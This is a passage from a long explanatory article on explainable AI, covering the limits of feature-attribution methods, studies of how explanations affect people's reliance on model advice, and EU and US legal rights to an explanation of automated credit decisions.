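- **Linear:** if the model just adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

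SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns what we can infer from the scores about the model's behaviour near a particular case, for example whether a small rise in income would help an applicant. It assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range we are asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

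Suppose we have two rival descriptions of the model's behaviour near the case, and some rule for choosing between them that uses only the scores. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of accepting the first description when it is true. Sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting the first when the second is true. Under the theorem,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with specificity and sensitivity both 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

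A model with one feature shows why. Suppose it estimates the risk of default from income, the applicant earns 25, and the baseline is an income of 40:

| Model | Risk at 25 | Risk at 28 | Risk at 40 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

1. Completeness fixes the score at the risk at 25 minus the risk at 40, which is 0.4 for both models.
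2. The risk at 28 doesn't enter the calculation, so it can be anything.
3. A rise in income to 28 therefore helps the applicant under model A and harms the applicant under model B, and nobody can tell from the score which model the lender uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, any behaviour near the case and any score, some model in the class has both that behaviour and that score. This is because we can change a model's outputs far from the case until it gets the score we chose. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that the output will rise with the feature, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it.

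The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on the models that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

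The theorem does not apply in every case. If the model is a simple scoring formula, all these methods recover its behaviour. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because that is what they measure. We can also skip the scores and run the model on the changes we care about. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for models of limited steepness, a test using about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of those that respond to any of ten features, with no false alarms.

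### Tests of current methods

Researchers have developed many more methods since these results, but none has proved reliable everywhere in recent tests. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that no method was best across all the kinds of tabular problem tested. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of that disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things.

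Results for images depend heavily on the type of network. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs. The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. On ResNet-50, an older design, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's heatmap was inside a box around the object in 98% of images. On EfficientViT-B2, a newer one, the figure was 55%, lower than the 61% expected from a random point. This test measures whether the heatmap locates the object, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water instead of the boat.

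The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the highest-scoring parts of an image first and see how quickly the network loses confidence. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. The figures are average confidence during the removal, so lower is better:

| How they removed each part | Random order | Grad-CAM's order |
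|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Made the network's attention skip it | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM scores barely above chance on the black-paint test but clearly above chance on the attention test. Real scans contain nothing like the black patches, so the patches probably confuse the network wherever they are. Poolpol and colleagues therefore trust the attention test more, but they studied a single network that was right only 57% of the time. They also found that most of the methods they compared highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan even though the methods' faithfulness scores differed widely, so a doctor can't tell whether a map is faithful by checking that it highlights the lesion.

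Saliency scores for language models have similar problems. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that some methods pick out a few words that are enough to produce the output, while others spread their scores over much of the prompt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for a model's internal features with the effects of intervening on those features. In the more favourable of its two set-ups, the correlation was 0.24 for the size of a feature's effect and 0.03 for its direction. Part of the gap may arise because the test scored features at one position in the text but changed them at every position.

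### A place to look

Saliency maps can still suggest what to test. Suppose an X-ray classifier's heatmap for "pneumonia" is centred on the corner label that identifies the hospital. A radiologist knows that the label isn't a sign of disease, and can guess that the classifier has learned which hospital has the sickest patients. Few people would think to test whether the label affects the prediction without seeing the map.

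But a bright label may be misleading too. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to some of the photographs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had the watermark. Networks trained on this version learned to use it, and did much worse once it no longer went with dogs. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks.

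All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, even for networks trained on images without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods seem to respond mainly to bright or sharp-edged parts of an image. The study didn't test Grad-CAM, which had passed the earlier sanity checks.

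The heatmap therefore gives the radiologist good reason to suspect that the label affects the diagnosis, but it doesn't prove it. A developer can test this by running the classifier again on a set of X-rays, first with the labels covered and then with labels swapped between hospitals. If the diagnoses change, the label was affecting them. The developer should run this test even if the label is dark on the map, because a low score doesn't show that the label has no effect.

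## Explanations for people who act on a model's advice

A radiologist who suspects that a model relies on hospital labels can ask a developer to test it, but with a patient waiting, the radiologist still has to decide whether to follow or override the model's output. A loan officer who can approve an application that the model refused has the same choice. Operators can err by following bad advice or by overriding good advice. An explanation helps them avoid both mistakes only if it looks different when the model is wrong than when it is right.

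### When a heatmap is evidence

Bayes' rule tells us how much a display should change an operator's confidence. Suppose a model reads 80% of scans correctly and shows a heatmap with each answer. The radiologist checks whether the heatmap looks sensible, for example whether it highlights the lung and not the corner of the image. The chance that the model is right, given a sensible heatmap, is

P(right | sensible) = P(sensible | right) × P(right) / [P(sensible | right) × P(right) + P(sensible | wrong) × P(wrong)]

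With invented numbers for two kinds of heatmap, the rule gives these results:

| | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible when the model is right | 90% | 90% |
| Looks sensible when the model is wrong | 85% | 30% |
| Chance that the model is right if the heatmap looks sensible | 81% | 92% |
| Chance that the model is right if the heatmap looks odd | 73% | 36% |

In 1,000 scans, the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Heatmap A looks sensible for 720 of the right answers and 170 of the wrong ones, so when A looks sensible, the model is right 81% of the time (720 out of 890). The radiologist already knew that the model was right 80% of the time, so A adds almost nothing. Heatmap B looks sensible for the same 720 right answers but only 60 of the wrong ones, so when B looks sensible, the model is right 92% of the time (720 out of 780).

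A sales demonstration that included only correct diagnoses would make the two heatmaps look equally good, because they differ only when the model is wrong.

Suppose the radiologist, working alone, gets 60% of any group of these scans right. If the radiologist follows the model when heatmap B looks sensible and decides alone otherwise, the score rises to about 85%. With heatmap A, the same policy gets about 79% right, slightly worse than always following the model, because the model is still more reliable than the radiologist when A looks odd.

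If heatmap A makes the radiologist feel nearly certain, it gives far more assurance than the evidence supports. Asking operators whether explanations make them trust a system more can't separate assurance from evidence. We have to look at what they do when the model is right and when it is wrong.

### Explanations with no content

In a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked 120 people at a library's copying machine to let the researcher go first. For small requests, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

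Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. A second got real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was. The third got "placebic" explanations, which were worded like reasons but had no content, such as that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

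Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. People who got empty explanations also gave the app higher ratings for trust than people who got none, and they rated the explanations about as sufficient as people who got real ones did. Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. They recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, because comparing them with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason.

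Empty or false explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. People may be harder to persuade about songs because they have their own opinions about them.

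An explanation can also make people trust a model too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) report an image classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen how it performed.

### More agreement, but not better judgement

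Studies that measure the accuracy of decisions have mostly found that explanations make people follow a model more often, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Earlier studies had found benefits only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team, so anything that made people defer to it would have helped. In the 2020 study, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement and only made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, right or wrong.

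*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for explanations in fluent prose. In the study, 320 people judged either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had no significant effect on people's accuracy, but people who saw them followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

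Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, came closest to testing pure assurance. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, and should have left people's confidence at 75%. But people who could see that the sources agreed followed the advice more often, while seeing a disagreement made no difference to their decisions.

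The participants' mistake was understandable. Two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one, and nobody had told them that these two were an exception. The experiment shows that people readily treat agreement as evidence, but it can't show whether they would make good use of a disagreement that signaled an error.

Written explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, but apparently by making people follow the advice more often. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. So if people distrust a fairly good model, even an explanation that only reassures them can improve their results, though it will make their results worse if the model deteriorates.

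### Doctors and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. Several hundred clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

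The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help, six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the predictions came from standard models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see the predictions either alone or with image-based explanations.

The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the clinicians' accuracy without help was 73%. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard models and their explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased models. Explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. US guidance had recommended explanations partly to help clinicians catch a model's errors, and this trial tested that use directly.

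The clinicians read written cases rather than treating patients, and each saw only a few predictions. With more experience, they might have learned to recognise the biased models. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that developers need better tools for showing clinicians why a model makes a decision. But an image of what a model relied on doesn't protect patients if clinicians can't use it to recognise that the model is biased.

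### Puzzles and logic questions

Explanations have helped people catch errors in some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared two tasks, using students with backgrounds in science and engineering. One was to complete a pattern of shapes, and the other was to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the main experiments, 100 people did the puzzles and 80 did the logic questions, in groups of 20. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right about six of them. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly:

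| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Shape puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| A heatmap | 55.0% | Not tested |
| An expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each possible answer | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people both accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. When the AI was right, people who saw the explanations chose its answer 89% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw only the answer. When it was wrong, the two groups found the correct answer 48% and 28% of the time. Explanations that only reassured people would have improved their accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

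The results were less clear for the puzzles. People who read explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while people who saw its probabilities corrected 38%. The paper's first version treated this as strong evidence that fluent explanations hide errors and that probabilities work better. In the revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the difference in error correction is not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and neither are the gains in accuracy over seeing the answer alone. The revision concludes that no form of support was best for both tasks.

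A smaller experiment with 27 people showed the AI's answer first and the explanation second, to separate their effects. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the answer, then stayed about the same when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. This is what we would expect if the explanation only reassured people, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

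Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems, but that people have to translate them into shapes to use them on a visual puzzle. The two tasks also used different models and explanations, so we can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered. The AI's probabilities need to be tested like any other display. On the logic questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which may be why seeing the probabilities didn't help.

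### What the studies show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks. People given an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by an average of 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given the predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of scores were ten percentage points, that second difference would be less than one point.

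Even this estimate may be too high, because the average effect of adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for scores that show which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Operators want to know whether the model's output is right, but a counterfactual is a better guide to what would change that output.

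These averages may hide conditions in which explanations work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, comparing each human-AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, the teams did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty around this estimate includes zero.

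Feedback should matter, because an operator applying Bayes' rule needs to know how often an explanation looks sensible when the model is wrong. Without seeing outcomes, nobody can learn that heatmap A is nearly worthless and heatmap B is useful. However, the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and none of them varied the feedback itself. Feedback also isn't enough by itself, since Marusich and colleagues gave it after every decision and their explanations didn't improve accuracy. Their participants made only 20 decisions after a short practice, which may have been too few to learn from.

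Reviews of medical studies are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explanations. But when a study compares doctors using an explained AI with doctors using no AI, any improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. For example, the review includes a study in which the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included saliency maps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led them to accept wrong advice. It also reports that clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations were correct.

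### Is accuracy enough in medicine?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out the argument in order to answer it. In outline, it goes:

1. Doctors have often used treatments that worked without knowing why they worked.
2. They were justified in doing so because they had evidence that the treatments worked.
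3. Where nobody understands the underlying causes well, a demand for explainable models may lead hospitals to choose less accurate ones.
4. Less accurate models miss more diseases and lead to more unnecessary tests.
5. So hospitals should choose the more accurate model, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

Others on this side ask for more than a good test score. Durán and Jongsma require a reliable process, which includes expert knowledge about what the model measures. A model that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail even if it tested well, because experts have no reason to think faces indicate criminality. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope to anyone who wants reassurance about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

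The third step is the easiest to dispute. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) point to readable models that perform as well as opaque ones in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. If a hospital can use a readable model that is just as accurate, London's argument gives it no reason to choose the opaque one.

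Buijsman's main objection is that patients receive the decisions of doctors who use a model, and those decisions may be less accurate than the model's own. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time, and they did no better than people without the AI. More accurate advice can also lead to worse decisions. In an experiment where 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, those with an AI that was right 85% of the time did worse than those with one that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort.

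Buijsman accepts that the usual feature scores and counterfactuals have done little to solve this problem. He replies that they have also done little to help people predict what a model will do, so they may not have given anyone much understanding. On this view, the experiments show that current methods produce poor explanations, but not whether good ones would help. That is fair, but the case for explanations in medicine then relies partly on methods that nobody has built yet.

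Mattioli and Pelillo think that the kind of explanation doctors need depends on the task. A list of influential features may be enough to tell a patient about a risk, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment needs to know what the treatment would change. They add that a patient has to trust both the doctor and the doctor's judgement of the model.

Both sides describe part of how a doctor should judge a model's answer. In the radiologist's example, the 80% comes from validation, and without it the radiologist would have no starting estimate to adjust after seeing a heatmap. If the explanation doesn't help the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones, and the model is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor will usually do best by following the model, as London's side would expect. But the 80% is an average over the patients in the validation study. It may not apply to a patient unlike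 them, or after the hospital buys a new scanner. Doctors then need some way to notice when a particular answer is wrong. The trial with biased models is strong evidence that image-based explanations don't yet provide one.

### Explanations that operators can check

The best results so far come from explanations that make the model's answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two experiments in which explanations designed to do this reduced reliance on wrong answers and improved overall performance. In one, the maze experiment, people could see that the AI's route went through a wall. The LSAT explanations may have worked for a similar reason, since readers can check each step of an argument against the text of the question. By contrast, the apartment model's weights showed people the cause of its mistake but didn't draw their attention to the three bathrooms.

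Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and two missed payments. A loan officer sees the explanation "two missed payments were enough for a refusal" and opens the applicant's bank statements. They show that one payment was only a day late, though the data supplier had recorded it as missed. The officer can then override the refusal for a good reason. A chart that attributed the refusal entirely to missed payments would look the same whether or not the supplier's record was correct. It would help only if it prompted the officer to check the statements.

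The explanation has to be faithful for this to work. If it wrongly gave the applicant's debt as the reason, the officer would check the debt, find the figure correct, and uphold the refusal. The check also has to be much quicker than making the decision from scratch, or a busy officer will skip it. The check can catch only some kinds of error. The bank statements can show that the model had the wrong number of missed payments, but not that two missed payments are a bad reason to refuse someone with a good income and little debt.

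Buijsman would rather avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because people can then only accept or reject that output. The lender could instead use its model to find entries on the form that conflict with the bank statements, and let the officer decide on the loan.

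## Explanations for people about whom a decision is made

A loan officer who doubts the model can open the bank statements and override it. Ana has only the lender's letter. She may want to understand the refusal, to get a loan next time, or to have the lender reverse its decision, and each aim takes different information:

| Ana's aim | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | Her missed payments were enough for a refusal, and so were her income and debt together |
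| Get a loan next time | She has to deal with her missed payments and with either her debt or her income, and where the cut-offs are |
| Overturn the refusal | Which facts the lender relied on, whether they were true, and what it would have decided if they were not |

Advice to a rejected loan applicant about her next application assumes that the lender was right about her. Being told to "pay off 2,000 of your debt" doesn't help her if she never owed the money. The EU's highest court sees the right to an explanation mainly as a means of contesting the decision.

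### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing more than it had already provided. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company disclosed nothing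 further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court.

The Vienna court now had to say exactly what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
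- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that these disclosures were accurate, so the company would have to provide a list of the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and the six months after hers. If the formula did not fit those scores, the company had presumably used a different one.

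The court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK had received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused to trust her to pay €10 a month. The company may have explained a calculation that had little to do with the refusal.

### Neither a formula nor every step

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires, and in February 2025 the Court ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can give her view and contest the decision. It can't refuse on the ground that the process is complicated.

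Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company can't explain a decision with raw records alone, such as a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company may still disclose them alongside an explanation.

In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court offers it only as one possibility.

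Ana's lender could follow this suggestion and still mislead her. If it varied one item at a time, it could truthfully write that no change to her missed payments, her income or her debt would have altered the result. The letter would not tell her which combinations of changes would have got her the loan. A national court could reasonably find that such a letter is not meaningful, but only if the judge noticed the omission.

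The Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but a list of data alone could hardly count as an explanation of the procedure and principles.

A company that wants to withhold something from the person as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which would include the expert's year of scores. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

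### Understanding an explanation and checking it

An explanation that CK can understand may still be false. "You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years" is clear, but she can't tell from the sentence whether it is true. To check it, an expert would have to recalculate her score from the formula or run the system again with a different entry. The expert therefore needs materials that would not explain the decision well to CK.

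The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can verify it. The Court of Justice did not impose that requirement. It pointed out that CK can check her own data under another part of the right of access. It also held that the company must explain any difference between its actual assessment and the favourable result it had sent her. But the judgment gives her no way to test the new explanation herself.

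A regulator can test the explanation for CK. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, even if the company claims it is a trade secret. It therefore seems sensible to give CK a short explanation and the authority the formula, her data and the comparable scores. This works only if the authority has the staff and the will to check. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court still had to decide what CK would receive.

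### The law in December 2026

Other laws give people in Ana's position similar rights, with different triggers:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic; human intervention; a chance to give their view and contest the decision | In force |
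| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with such effects on the output of a listed high-risk system | A clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | High-risk rules postponed to 2 December 2027 |
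| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender takes adverse action, such as a refusal | Specific reasons | In force, but the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on complex models |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A consequential decision | An explanation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to those based "solely" on automated processing. A December 2023 Court of Justice ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, largely prevents lenders from avoiding these rules by having a clerk approve each refusal. As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) explains, producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, since automated processing only has to be involved.

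It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, moved the start of the rules for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. However, *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. One could therefore argue that Article 86 already applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more cautious view that the article's practical reach follows the timetable for high-risk systems.

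Even in 2028, Ana might not be able to use Article 86. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. But the phrase "to the extent" might still allow Article 86 to fill any gaps the directive leaves.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that a lender can't excuse itself by claiming its model is too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the Bureau withdrew them on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and its regulation, but they can no longer rely on the circulars for how it applies to AI. A notice to Ana might list "missed payments" and "debt too high for income". Those are her two sufficient reasons,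 but the list doesn't show that each was enough on its own.

None of these laws names a method of explanation. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) reviews what European law requires. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul say that such work does not systematically match legal requirements to methods, and they attempt to do so. They read Article 86 as requiring faithful, stable and simple explanations of individual decisions. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings into a score. SHAP scored highest for Article 86, with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, with 0.68.

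These scores are a rough guide at best. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP got full marks for including every feature that influences the output and no others, but Ana can't learn from her SHAP scores that she has to change two things. A method can do well on this scale and still be of little use to her if the explanation is meant to help her contest the refusal.

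### What makes a decision wrong?

To contest a refusal, Ana needs to show that it was wrong, which could mean several things. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the possibilities by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if Ana would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is simply

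d* = y

where 1 means approve. "Normatively" refers to the lender's aim, not to what is morally right.

Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender has to go by probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender will accept. The epistemically correct decision is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

This decision can still turn out badly, as when a safe borrower falls ill and defaults. The lender doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate p̂, and its record of the applicant, x̃, may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

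d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The actual decision can therefore go wrong because the model is inaccurate, because the record is, or because the features leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues arrange the resulting complaints from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether the applicant would repay | New evidence that overrules the decision |
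| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what the applicant's true features warrant | Errors in the data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | Some similar applicant would get the wrong decision | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with sound intuitions |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar applicant | LIME, combined with sound intuitions |

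Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse the decision, and the common explanation methods reach only the bottom two.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by revealing something absurd. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data, and it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money made the applicant safer.

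Something is clearly wrong with this tree. It was right in about 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But the applicant can't conclude that the refusal was the mistake, because the lender could reply that it should have refused both amounts.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how a correct decision can sit next to a wrong one. Suppose a single number x measures an applicant's finances, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. Its model estimates 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest:

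| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that an almost identical applicant at 0.26 would get the loan. Similar people should normally get the same decision, so at least one decision is wrong. In this case the approval is wrong, and the applicant at 0.20 has no grounds to contest the refusal.

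LIME has a similar limit. When x is between 0.60 and 0.65, the model's estimate falls as the applicant's finances improve, so LIME gives x a negative weight. This weight correctly reflects a fault in the estimates, but the model still makes the right decision for every applicant in that range.

Anchors looks for a rule that nearly always determines the model's decision in similar cases, such as "two or more missed payments, refuse". An applicant might object that large savings are reason enough to lend to anyone. If so, the model wrongly refuses some people with both large savings and two or more missed payments, but the applicant may not be one of them.

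All this assumes that the intuitions are sound, which they sometimes aren't. For example, a lender can have a good reason to approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who can't legally take on the debt.

### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to change its decision if it takes its own standards seriously.

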